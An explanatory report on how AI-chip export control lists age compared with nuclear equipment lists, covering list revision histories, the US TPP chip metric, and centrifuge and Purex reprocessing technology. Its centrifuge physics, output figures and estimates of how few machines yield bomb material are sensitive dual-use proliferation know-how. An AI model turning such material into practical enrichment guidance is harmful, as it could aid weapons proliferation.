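# How fast AI hardware control lists go out of date, compared with nuclear equipment lists

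## What is a control list, and how does it go out of date?

A control list is a technical list of items that people must declare, license or report under an agreement or a law. Governments keep such lists for weapons and for the much larger class of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Listed dual-use goods include infrared cameras, uranium enrichment equipment and, since 2022, the chips that train artificial intelligence. A typical entry names a piece of equipment and gives numbers for it, such as a minimum speed or a range of sizes. Officials choose those numbers to fit the technology of the time, so an entry can go out of date as the technology changes. Enrichment equipment has changed slowly for decades, while AI chips change almost every year, so two lists written in the same style can go out of date at very different rates.

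In the seventeenth century, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius sorted goods into those useful only in war, those of no use in war, and those useful in both war and peace. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) traces this scheme forward to the 1909 Declaration of London, which had a list for each class. The Declaration failed quickly because any state could move goods to a stricter list on its own, and during the First World War nearly all trade became contraband. Permanent peacetime lists spread later, especially in the Cold War, when the United States and its allies agreed on goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. A control list defines the goods to be controlled. The wider export control system, in Evans's account, assumes that officials can define these goods, that they know whom to keep them from, and that they can stop the transfer.

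### Restricting and declaring

An exporter needs permission to export items on a restricting list. One such list is the trigger list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that sell nuclear technology. It names nuclear items whose export requires international safeguards, which are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the guidelines in an IAEA (2007) circular, suppliers should authorise such transfers only after the recipient's government has given formal assurances, including that it will bring a new safeguards agreement into force if the existing one ends. The US chip rules also restrict exports, since the exporter must apply for a licence and the government may refuse it.

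States report their trade in the items on a declaration list, but the list does not restrict that trade. The main example is Annex II of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), the standard text for a voluntary extra agreement that gives inspectors a wider view of a state's nuclear work. Every quarter, the state reports what listed items it exported, how many it sent, where the buyer intends to use them and when they left. The importing state confirms the reports if the IAEA asks. Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, stressed that the annexes, which nobody has amended since 1997, serve to complete the IAEA's picture of a state's activities and do not control transfers.

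The effects of an outdated list depend on which kind it is. When a restricting list is out of date, dangerous goods leave without a licence or harmless ones wait for one, and sellers have a strong motive to build products that fall just outside the list. An outdated declaration list leaves inspectors unaware of some trade or gives them reports of little use. Reporting a sale is a much smaller burden for a seller than being refused a licence, so sellers are probably less likely to design products to avoid a declaration list, though a state with a secret programme has other reasons to avoid it.

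### The parts of an entry

Each entry is a description, and somebody has to decide whether a real object matches it. Evans gave the example of an infrared camera, which isn't listed under that name in the European Union's dual-use list. Its exporter must look under imaging cameras with a certain type of detector array that responds to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres. Translation can also change what an entry covers. In Russian, an international entry on unmanned aircraft also covered model aeroplanes, so the member states had to agree on a note excluding them.

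Precise entries of this sort let an exporter check a product without much guesswork, but officials must keep updating them. Broad entries, such as "specially designed for military use", need less updating but more people to interpret them. Precision also adds complexity. After the first US chip rule of 2022, one commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that writes and administers export rules for dual-use goods, rejected the complaint in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) but still simplified the calculations.

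Many entries combine precise numbers with a broad phrase, as the Annex II entry for rotor tubes does. A rotor tube is the spinning cylinder in a gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by whirling uranium gas until the heavier atoms drift outwards. The tube's wall moves at around 300 metres per second or more, so it must be made of a material that is very strong for its weight. The entry therefore gives dimensions and material strengths, but it applies only to cylinders "especially designed or prepared" for the purpose, a phrase from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mayhew explained the phrase using another entry, under which a metal vessel counts as a reactor pressure vessel only if its maker designed or prepared it to hold a reactor core.

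An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, is the chip that others are usually compared with.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside a processor and feeds it data quickly. Without it, a fast processor is idle much of the time. US rules list HBM separately from processors, and a January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) limits both memory bandwidth and computing speed.

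Advanced packaging joins several processor dies (single pieces of silicon) and memory stacks into one component. This makes it unclear what counts as one chip, which matters because two dies that each fall below a control list's limit may exceed it together. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, US rules require exporters to calculate performance at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board.

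A number format is the way a chip stores a number. FP16 uses 16 bits and FP4 uses four. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise but lets the chip do more operations per second, so a chip's stated speed means little without the number format.

The US measure of chip performance, total processing performance (TPP), takes account of this by multiplying speed by bit length:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

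A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Nvidia's own figure for the H100, 989 trillion FP16 operations per second, already counts both, which makes 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Hence:

TPP of the H100 = 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

An exporter repeats the calculation for every bit length the chip supports and keeps the highest result. The H100's score is also a unit, the H100-equivalent, for describing larger installations. A November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP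 of 12,000,000, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H100-equivalents.

These terms divide both entries into the same four parts. The chip column lists the conditions for a full licence requirement in the 2023 version of the US entry.

| Part of the entry | Centrifuge rotor tube (Annex II, 5.1.1(b)) | AI chip (US entry 3A090.a) |
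|---|---|---|
| Item | Thin-walled cylinder | Integrated circuit, including several chips on one board |
| Measured parameter | Wall thickness, diameter, strength of the material | TPP, performance density |
| Threshold | Wall of 12 mm or less; diameter of 75 to 400 mm; if of maraging steel, a tensile strength of at least 2.05 × 10⁹ N/m² | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
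| Qualifying phrase | "Especially designed or prepared" | "Designed or marketed for use in datacenters" |

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres, excluding memory stacks and any dies made with older, flat transistors. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 reaches the density limit if its logic fits into about 270 square millimetres. CSET read the density test as a way to separate newer, more efficient chips from older ones. Officials probably wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600, but that change alone would have caught gaming chips and discontinued data-centre models. To decide whether the qualifying phrase applies to a chip, BIS and company lawyers look at its advertising and at features such as a high-bandwidth connection socket.

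None of the numbers in the rotor tube entry measures how much enrichment the centrifuge does, so an engineer could improve the machine considerably and still use a tube that fits the entry. The chip entry measures output directly, and chip companies compete by raising output. The H100 was at more than three times the higher TPP limit when BIS wrote that limit, and later chips are even further above it. The newest products therefore stay covered. The problems come from cheaper products whose output is rising towards the limit, and from products designed to stay just under it.

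### Four ways of ageing

A control list can fail to match the technology in two ways. Over-coverage means the list includes goods that no longer matter, usually because ordinary products have reached an old threshold. Under-coverage means it misses goods that do matter, because they are new, built differently, or designed to fall below a threshold. The revision lag is the time between when a list stops matching the technology and when a corrected list takes effect.

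The simplest way for a control list to go out of date is for ordinary goods to reach its threshold. In 2006 one US entry still began at 6 million theoretical operations per second, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a personal-computer processor from 1985. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) makes this comparison, and it converted the limit into new units without changing its level. The entry served anti-terrorism controls, which officials may have wanted to be broad, but by then almost all computers exceeded the limit.

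The opposite error occurs when a list leaves out items it should cover. Annex II describes reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel, almost entirely as one process that uses acid and solvents. A few countries are now developing methods that use electrorefiners, which recover uranium from spent fuel with an electric current. Mayhew pointed out that the annex has no entry for electrorefiners. Sellers can also create such a gap on purpose. The 2022 US chip rule included a limit on the speed at which chips exchange data, and Nvidia legally designed chips for China that stayed below it. BIS judged that these chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, and stopped using that speed as a criterion.

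The third way a list goes out of date is that its measure stops tracking what matters. This is harder to see because the entry and its threshold can still look up to date. By 2006 the US formula for computer speed rated clusters of cheap, widely available processors the same as specially built vector supercomputers, although the Bureau of Industry and Security considered the vector machines much more important for national security. Changing the threshold would not have fixed this, because the formula ranked the machines wrongly at any level. Officials had to agree on a new formula, and people had been proposing alternatives since 1999.

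Finally, a list may rely on an outside standard that goes out of date. Annex II identifies reactor coolant pumps partly by their certification to "NC-1", an American engineering standard that has changed since 1997. States may therefore fail to report pumps that only the newer standard covers, or report pumps that it no longer covers. This is the least serious of the four problems because the entry also accepts "equivalent standards". Mayhew did not regard the old reference as a direct loophole.

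No treaty with a list of AI hardware is in force, so nobody has yet seen how one goes out of date, but drafts exist. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full agreement that would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside monitored sites. They conceded that the political will for it does not exist.

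The evidence on how lists go out of date has to come from three other records: the nuclear lists, the limits that the United States and its partners once placed on computer exports, and the US chip rules since 2022. None of them perfectly matches an AI treaty list. The nuclear lists are international and some of them support an inspection system, as an AI treaty list probably would, but they cover technology that changes slowly. The old computer limits covered technology that changed quickly, and by 2005 changing the shared formula required the agreement of some forty states. The chip rules cover exactly the right hardware, but a single government writes them and can change them alone, which no treaty body could do.

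## How often have nuclear equipment lists been revised?

Nuclear suppliers have revised the lists they use to restrict exports every three or four years on average. The IAEA's member states have never revised Annex II, although it began as a copy of one of those lists. The lists cover much the same equipment, so changes in technology can't explain why suppliers have revised theirs more often.

Two groups of governments keep the lists that restrict nuclear exports. The Zangger Committee started meeting in 1971 to agree on which nuclear equipment counts as "especially designed or prepared" under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed in 1975, after India's nuclear test, and its trigger list is slightly broader than the committee's. Since 1992 the group has also kept a dual-use list, which includes flow-forming machines that can shape centrifuge rotors.

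The Zangger Committee (2026) dated every change to its list in a paper for that year's treaty review conference. For the Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists, VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* gives the revisions up to 2013, and Goodman and Stern's *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* continues the count to 2022. The IAEA published new versions of both lists on 21 April 2026, according to slides from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026).

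| List | First published | Later changes | Number | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex II | 1997 | None | 0 | None in 29 years |
| Suppliers' trigger list | 1978 | 1992, 1995, 1997–98, 2000, 2002, 2003, 2005, 2006, 2007, 2011, 2012, 2013, one more before 2019, 2019, 2026 | 15 | 3.2 years (2.4 since 1992) |
| Suppliers' dual-use list | 1992 | Eight from 1995 to 2013, two more before 2022, then 2022 and 2026 | 12 | 2.8 years |
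| Zangger Committee list | 1974 | 1978, 1984, 1985, 1990, 1992, 1994, 1996, 2000, 2008, 2009, 2014, 2017, 2020, 2025 | 14 | 3.7 years |

Each average covers the period from first publication to the latest change. Goodman and Stern counted 14 changes to the Zangger list by 2020, one more than the committee's history lists up to that date. Using their count would shorten the Zangger average to about 3.4 years.

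These counts overstate how much the lists changed. The suppliers publish their trading rules in the same document as the trigger list, and some revisions mainly concerned the rules. The Zangger change of 2009 only corrected minor errors. The changes also vary greatly in size. From 2010 to 2013, a full review of both of the suppliers' lists produced 54 amendments, according to the group's own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, counted 53. The group reported only one list change from its 2025 meeting. Members lowered the temperature range in the entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by expanding it through a turbine, and added helium to the entry.

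An average also obscures the long gaps between revisions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was inactive from 1978 to 1991, and its trigger list went 14 years without a revision. The Zangger list once went almost eight years without one, from March 2000 to February 2008.

New technology accounts for only some of the changes. The Zangger Committee's history links the centrifuge details added in 1984 to developments of the previous decade, and describes a 1985 reprocessing change as similar. Several later additions covered old methods. The committee listed equipment for gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by pushing it through porous barriers, in 1990 and equipment for electromagnetic separation in 1994, although the United States had used both methods in the 1940s. An interval of three or four years between revisions therefore mostly reflects how often officials meet and tidy the text, and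 the equipment itself has changed more slowly.

A revised list also takes time to reach national law. The Nuclear Suppliers Group announces changes after each annual meeting and sends them to the IAEA for official publication every three years. Each government chooses whether to act on the announcement or the publication. WorldECR's *US amends EAR to conform with export controls agreed with NSG* (2023) reported that a US rule of August 2023 implemented changes the group had agreed in 2019 and 2022. The oldest changes therefore took about four years to reach US law, on top of the time the group took to agree on them.

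### The amendment rule for Annex II

In February 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors endorsed a scheme for states to report nuclear exports voluntarily. The scheme used the suppliers' trigger list. When the suppliers changed that list in April 1994, the Board updated the scheme to match by December, eight months later. It made one more change, to the definition of nuclear-grade graphite, in March 1996.

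Negotiators then took over this list as Annex II of the Model Additional Protocol with little debate. According to Mayhew in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, Richard Hooper, an IAEA official, told them he "could not imagine any list that had been discussed at greater length". Most of the text was already three years old when the Board approved the protocol in May 1997 and is now more than 32 years old.

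The negotiators did expect to update it. They disagreed about who should approve the changes: the Board alone, the general conference of all member states, or each state that had signed a protocol. Belgium proposed a compromise, which became Article 16(b). Goodman and Stern reconstructed how it should work:

1. Someone proposes an amendment, and the Board sets up a working group of experts. Any IAEA member state may join and send its own expert.
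2. The group discusses the proposal and normally decides by consensus. Its report has no legal effect.
3. The Board accepts, rewrites or rejects the advice.
4. An amendment that the Board adopts takes effect four months later.

The change then applies to every additional protocol in force, and no state has to sign or ratify anything. This procedure is very simple by the standards of treaty law. The chairman of the negotiations defended it by saying the annexes would need review more often than the rest of the text.

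Goodman and Stern found that no state had formally proposed an amendment by 2023. The protocol that Saint Vincent and the Grenadines signed with the IAEA in spring 2025 still has the old reactor exemption and the old pump standard, so no amendment had taken effect by then, and there is no sign of one since.

Member states came closest to updating the annexes through Committee 25, a two-year advisory committee that the Board set up in 2005 to look for ways to strengthen safeguards. It met six times and considered many proposals, including an update of the annexes, but ended in 2007 without agreeing on any recommendations. Mayhew blamed its political character, which he thought it had from the start, and argued that a working group under Article 16(b) would have to remain technical. Committee 25 was not such a group, so its failure is only indirect evidence about the amendment rule, though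 it does show how member states behaved when an update was proposed.

Disuse has probably made the rule harder to use. Goodman and Stern said that governments now see the "simplified" process as a significant hurdle because so much time has passed. Mayhew feared that the rule could go unused for so long that invoking it would be a political act. The Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group also decide by consensus, so the need for consensus can't fully explain the disuse. But their members are suppliers who meet regularly and have technical experts at hand. An IAEA working group would have to be set up specially, and it would be open to states that have complained about suppliers writing requirements without them.

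### Annex II and the current trigger list

Annex II started as a copy of the trigger list, so the differences between them are changes the suppliers have made since. The right-hand column below comes from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023), which members agreed to in July 2023. The April 2026 publication combined that text with the decisions of the next two years.

| Equipment | Annex II | Trigger list, July 2023 |
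|---|---|---|
| **Centrifuges** | | |
| Rotor tubes, bellows, baffles and end caps | Diameter of 75 to 400 mm | Diameter of 75 to 650 mm |
| Maraging steel (a very strong alloy) for rotors | Tensile strength of at least 2.05 × 10⁹ N/m² | At least 1.95 × 10⁹ N/m² |
| Molecular pumps | Internal diameter of 75 to 400 mm | Typically 75 to 650 mm |
| Magnetic bearings | Perhaps only passive bearings | Passive and active bearings |
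| Motor stators | 600 to 2,000 Hz, 50 to 1,000 volt-amperes | 600 Hz or more, 40 volt-amperes or more |
| Shut-off and control valves | No entry | Entry 5.2.3 |
| Mass spectrometers | Magnetic or quadrupole types | Any type that meets the specifications |
| **Reprocessing** | | |
| Machines that open spent fuel | Cutting, chopping and shearing | Also machines that strip off the metal casing |
| Dissolvers | Tanks shaped to prevent a chain reaction | Special shape no longer necessary |
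| Solvent extractors | Must resist nitric acid | Same |
| Storage vessels | Must resist nitric acid | Same |
| Neutron measurement systems | No entry | Entry 3.5 |
| Plutonium conversion systems | In the reprocessing section | In the conversion section |
| Electrorefiners | No entry | No entry in the reprocessing section |

The clearest change is to the rotor tubes, where the suppliers raised the upper limit on diameter from 400 to 650 mm and left the lower limit alone. A government that exports a bare rotor tube 500 mm across must therefore first obtain the safeguards assurances that the trigger list requires, but it need not report the sale under Annex II. The phrase "especially designed or prepared" does not close this gap, because a tube must meet the size limits as well. Mayhew suggested revisiting the old range, which reflected the centrifuge designs of the 1990s, but did not say whether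 to widen or narrow it.

All the numerical changes in the table widen coverage. For instance, a lower strength limit brings in weaker steels. The annex has therefore come to cover less than its parent list. The largest numerical differences are in the reactor sections. Annex II covers reactor graphite only when a country receives more than 30 tonnes in a year, while the trigger list starts at 1 kilogram. For the zirconium tubes that hold reactor fuel, the limits are 500 kilograms in Annex II and 10 kilograms in the trigger list.

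Much of the text has hardly changed. Both lists still introduce reprocessing with the same statement that Purex, which uses acid and a solvent, is the most common method, and their entries for solvent extractors are nearly identical.

### The gaps that Mayhew found

Mayhew considered 38 technologies and chose 12 for case studies, nine of which relate to Annex II. He meant them as illustrations, so they do not measure what share of the annex is out of date. Five are the most relevant to how the annex has aged.

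The first concerns the valves that regulate or shut off the flow of uranium gas to individual machines in a centrifuge plant. Unlike ordinary industrial valves, they must resist corrosion and work under vacuum. A state that wanted to enrich uranium would have to make or import them. The Zangger Committee added such valves to its list in February 2008. Annex II has been behind on this item for more than 18 years, which is the revision lag with the best-documented dates in the nuclear record.

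The trigger list now includes neutron measurement systems, which track the uranium and plutonium in a reprocessing plant's tanks and help prevent an accidental chain reaction. Makers usually configure them for a particular plant, so an export would be a strong sign that the buyer is reprocessing or plans to.

Electrorefiners are a harder case because gold and silver refiners use them too, and the designs for spent fuel differ from country to country. Mayhew thought that a radiation heat shield and a corrosion-resistant vessel could identify the nuclear versions. By July 2023 the suppliers had not added an entry for electrorefiners to their reprocessing section, which suggests that writing a good description is part of the difficulty.

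Annex II also exempts "zero energy" reactors, those designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. The trigger list has no such exemption. At 100 grams a year, a reactor would need 80 years to make 8 kilograms, the amount from which the IAEA assumes a state might build a bomb. Mayhew worried more about laboratory work with small quantities, and about reactors that run on thorium. These produce uranium-233, which could also be used in a weapon but does not count toward the plutonium limit. However, a note to the entry says that reactors designed for sustained operation at significant power never count as zero-energy reactors, whatever they produce. Among thorium reactors, only small ones can therefore be exempt.

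The last gap is in the pump entry. Mayhew noted that it cited an expired standard, "NC-1", and mentioned only pumps, although gas-cooled reactors use circulators to move their coolant. About three percent of commercial reactors were gas-cooled when he wrote, all of them in Britain and due to close, but China was finishing a new design. The trigger list now names circulators and cites a different section of the American engineering code.

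The suppliers have dealt with four of the five problems. Experts from dozens of governments have already agreed on suitable wording for those four, and the IAEA could copy it, as it did in 1994. Mayhew stressed that the IAEA does not have to, because Annex II has been legally independent of the trigger list since its adoption.

### Has the old annex done any harm?

Neither Mayhew nor Goodman and Stern name a case in which a gap in Annex II hid a weapons programme or delayed its discovery. That is weak evidence of safety, because if nobody had to report a sale, no record would show that a report was missing. The IAEA could still notice such a sale, since its analysts compare states' declarations with public trade data and can ask a government to explain a discrepancy. States must also submit the design of a new reactor long before any fuel arrives, so a buyer would struggle to hide a reactor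 by using the zero-energy exemption.

Gaps in the restricting lists have done harm. While the Nuclear Suppliers Group was inactive, Iraq bought dual-use goods that no supplier list covered and used them to build equipment that was on the trigger list. According to Mayhew, it also chose electromagnetic separation partly because it could buy the magnet material without export control problems. The suppliers created their dual-use list in 1992, after inspectors uncovered the programme. The problem in both cases was a missing category of goods, not out-of-date numbers, so adjusting the existing entries more often would not have helped.

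Mayhew, Goodman and Stern all favour a review of Annex II, but some of their evidence supports leaving it unchanged. Lists that restrict trade already cover most of what the annex lacks. A review could fail, as Committee 25 did, or provoke the same resentment as the suppliers' lists if states mistook the annex for a means of restricting trade. It could also remove entries. Mayhew thought experts might drop nuclear-grade graphite, which has become much easier to obtain. Every state with a protocol would have four months to start reporting new items, even though the United States took about four years to adopt some of the suppliers' changes.

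Waiting is reasonable when equipment changes this slowly, as long as the suppliers keep revising their own lists. The case for waiting is weakest for electrorefiners, which have no specific entry in the reprocessing section of either list.

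## Why has enrichment and reprocessing equipment changed so slowly?

Leaving Annex II unrevised makes sense only if the equipment on it changes slowly. Reprocessing equipment does, since the standard method dates from 1950. Gas centrifuges have changed more, and the best do about 750 times as much enrichment as the first practical design. The centrifuge entries are still useful, mainly because a bomb takes about as much material as it did in 1945 and an old centrifuge can still produce it.

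### How a gas centrifuge works

Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium has about 90 percent. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass.

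In a centrifuge, uranium hexafluoride gas flows into a rotor that spins in a vacuum. Wood, Glaser and Kemp explained in *Physics Today* (2008) that the heavier molecules gather at the wall only slightly more than the lighter ones. A slow vertical circulation makes this small difference much larger by carrying the lighter gas to the top and the heavier gas to the bottom. Scoops at the two ends draw off the enriched and depleted gas.

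Operators connect centrifuges in series to reach a higher enrichment than one machine can, and in parallel to process more gas. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is typically 1.2 to 1.5 times higher in a centrifuge's enriched stream than in its waste, compared with at most 1.004 times for a stage of gaseous diffusion, an older method. Even first-generation centrifuges reach weapons grade in 30 to 40 stages.

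The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much work a machine does in separating the isotopes. The physicist Paul Dirac derived the most that a single centrifuge can do:

maximum output = Dρ × (ΔM × v² ÷ 2RT)² × πL ÷ 2

Here v is the speed of the rotor wall and L is the rotor's length. ΔM is the mass difference between the isotopes, R is the gas constant, T is the temperature, and Dρ is a nearly constant property of the gas. A designer can therefore change little except speed and length.

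Doubling the length of a centrifuge rotor doubles its output. Doubling its speed would in theory multiply output by 16, but in fast machines the gain is closer to four, because almost all the gas is pressed against the wall and the middle of the rotor is nearly empty. *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser, 2008) models both effects. In its model, a one-metre rotor at 485 metres per second produces 6 SWU a year out of a theoretical 13, and a five-metre rotor at 750 metres per second produces 97 out of 370.

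A rotor that spins too fast tears itself apart. Its top speed is roughly the square root of the ratio of its material's strength to its density. Maraging steel that just meets the strength threshold in Annex II, with a density of about 8,000 kilograms per cubic metre, could reach about 506 metres per second. Glaser gives a ceiling of about 500 metres per second for steel rotors and 350 for aluminium ones. The threshold therefore corresponds to a physical limit, and it does not rise every year as a measure of the best available product would.

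### Sixty years of centrifuge output

The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe developed his centrifuge as a prisoner in the Soviet Union and rebuilt it at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied later designs from Urenco, the British-German-Dutch enrichment company, and these became Pakistan's P-1 and P-2 centrifuges. Khan then sold the P-1 to Iran, which called its version the IR-1.

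The figures below come from Glaser and, for the Iranian machines, from Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025). Many are estimates, because governments have kept centrifuge research secret since 1960. The last column uses each machine's output to show how many would be needed to make the uranium for one bomb in a year. The IAEA assumes a state might build a bomb from 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Producing that much at 90 percent enrichment takes about six tonnes of natural uranium and 5,360 SWU, if the waste retains 0.3 percent uranium-235.

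| Machine | Original design or first test | Rotor material | Output (SWU a year) | Machines for one bomb a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zippe | 1940s–50s | Aluminium | 0.44 | 12,200 |
| Pakistani P-1 | 1960s–70s | Aluminium | 2–3 | 1,800–2,700 |
| Pakistani P-2 | 1960s–70s | Maraging steel | 5–6 | 890–1,070 |
| Urenco TC-12 | 1990s | Carbon fibre | 40 | 130 |
| Urenco TC-21 | 2000s | Carbon fibre | 100 | 54 |
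| US AC100 | 2000s | Carbon fibre | 330 | 16 |
| Iranian IR-1 | Late 1990s | Aluminium, maraging steel | 0.8 | 6,700 |
| Iranian IR-2m | 2009 | Carbon fibre, maraging steel | 4–5 | 1,100–1,300 |
| Iranian IR-6 | 2013 | Carbon fibre | 6–10 | 540–890 |
| Iranian IR-9 | 2021 | Carbon fibre | 34–50 | 110–160 |

Centrifuge output grew by an average of 13 percent a year from Zippe's machine in 1960 to the TC-21 in about 2005, or by 16 percent a year if the AC100 is the endpoint. At those rates, output doubled roughly every five or six years, which is not slow. Much of the gain came from longer rotors. Zippe's was 30 centimetres long, and the AC100's is about 12 metres.

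Progress was also uneven. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Back to the future*, American centrifuges were each doing about 200 SWU a year by the late 1970s. Output then improved by less than 2 percent a year up to the AC100. If the AC100 is still the best machine in 2026, the average annual improvement since 1960 falls to between 10 and 11 percent.

Iran's best centrifuges improved faster, by 18 to 20 percent a year from the IR-1 to the IR-9. The upper figures for its newer models come from Iranian officials, who may have used a different unit that makes output look 1.47 times as high. That would explain the whole gap between the low and high figures for the IR-9.

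The machines a country runs are often much older designs. In May 2025 Iran had one IR-9 installed, and it was not producing enriched uranium. A third of Iran's roughly 22,000 installed centrifuges were IR-1s. The average machine did about 3.8 SWU a year, less than the European design behind the P-2 had done decades earlier. This average weights each model by the number installed and uses the midpoint of each output range. These figures predate the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. A further campaign began in March 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*.

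Electricity companies probably have only a modest incentive to pay for better centrifuges. Wood, Glaser and Kemp calculated that even if enrichment cost three times the market price, nuclear power would cost less than 10 percent more. Companies are still building centrifuges. In October 2026, the American company Centrus shipped the first new one for a multibillion-dollar expansion in Ohio, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion* (2026).

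### The Purex process

Reprocessing equipment really has changed slowly. Chemists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee proposed the Purex process in 1950, and the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina began using it on an industrial scale in 1954. Sheldon, in *Experience with Processing Irradiated Fuel at the Savannah River Plant (1954-1976)*, described the main steps, which operators carry out by remote control behind thick concrete:

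1. Chemicals remove the fuel's aluminium jacket, and nitric acid dissolves the uranium inside.
2. The operators mix the acid with a solvent containing tributyl phosphate. Uranium and plutonium move into the solvent, while the highly radioactive fission products stay in the acid.
3. A chemical treatment makes the plutonium move back into a watery solution, leaving the uranium in the solvent.
4. Each metal goes through a second round of solvent extraction to remove the remaining fission products.
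5. The plant turns the plutonium into metal and the uranium into an oxide.

Purex replaced two earlier methods at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state. The wartime method made plutonium settle out of solution in batches and sent the uranium to the waste tanks. The next, Redox, ran continuously and recovered both metals, but used a more hazardous solvent than Purex. *The Purex Process*, a Hanford report, listed the safer solvent among Purex's advantages. Hanford's Purex plant opened in 1956 and, according to Hanford Site's *Plutonium Uranium Extraction Plant (PUREX)*, ran until 1988 with an eleven-year break.

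Purex is still the standard reprocessing method, mainly because it left little to improve. Savannah River had used it to process about 30,000 tonnes of uranium by the end of 1976, recovering more than 99.5 percent of the uranium and plutonium and cutting contamination by fission products more than a millionfold. A replacement could raise the yield by at most half a percentage point and might require a new shielded plant. *Purex: process and equipment performance*, a 1986 paper from the Savannah River Laboratory, reported that the process had undergone only minor modifications in more than 30 years and that no serious contender would replace it soon.

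### A danger fixed by physics

The nuclear properties of plutonium and enriched uranium largely determine how much of either a bomb needs to sustain a rapid chain reaction. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA's figure today is 8 kilograms. Better design can reduce the amount, and Mayhew cited an estimate that 2 to 4 kilograms might be enough. Even so, the requirement has fallen at most threefold since 1945, while centrifuge output has risen 750-fold.

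An old machine is therefore still enough to make uranium for a bomb. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that nearly any state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s. Kemp estimated that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant of these centrifuges that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

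Officials who keep the lists can therefore leave the entries for old machines in place. Fewer of the newer centrifuges are needed to do the same job, but their parts usually still fit the old descriptions. The entries also rarely cover ordinary products by accident, since few contain anything like a centrifuge rotor. AI hardware lacks this stability because the computing needed for a given capability falls over time.

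Better centrifuges make a secret plant easier to hide. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) identified this as the main risk of Iran's newer models. Sixteen large centrifuges fit into a much smaller building than 6,700 IR-1s. This makes inspectors' work harder, but it does not require a new list entry as long as the parts still match the existing ones.

The strongest objection is that even an accurate list may not stop anyone from building a centrifuge. Kemp thought that states could now build a basic one without foreign help or any materials that exporters could control. American officials had seen part of this problem long before. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes US Atomic Energy Commission studies from about 1960, which estimated that countries with little industry would need about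 eight years, although they would also need outside assistance.

Iran's record partly supports Kemp. In 2011 a United Nations panel listed critical centrifuge items that Iran could not make. Ten years later, Voûte and Lincy judged that these items were probably no longer bottlenecks. They also reported that Iran had tried to buy metals and electrical equipment with specifications just below the control list thresholds. Slow technical change does not prevent this kind of evasion, so nuclear lists have a mild form of the problem BIS faced with Nvidia's chips for China.

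### How far newer methods have strained the lists

Carbon fibre brought the largest increase in rotor speed, from about 500 metres per second to 600 in the late 1980s and perhaps 900 in the AC100. Annex II covered this change with little difficulty because Urenco was already using carbon fibre when the negotiators met, and the annex names fibre composites alongside steel and aluminium.

The annex's diameter range of 75 to 400 millimetres has also mostly held up. The P-1, P-2, TC-12, TC-21, IR-1 and IR-2m all have rotors between about 100 and 200 millimetres wide. Zippe's original rotor was 74 millimetres wide by Glaser's figures, just below the range. The important exception is the AC100, whose rotor tubes are about 600 millimetres wide, within the suppliers' wider range but outside the annex's. A complete rotor assembly of that width would still be reportable, because the annex gives no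 diameter for assemblies.

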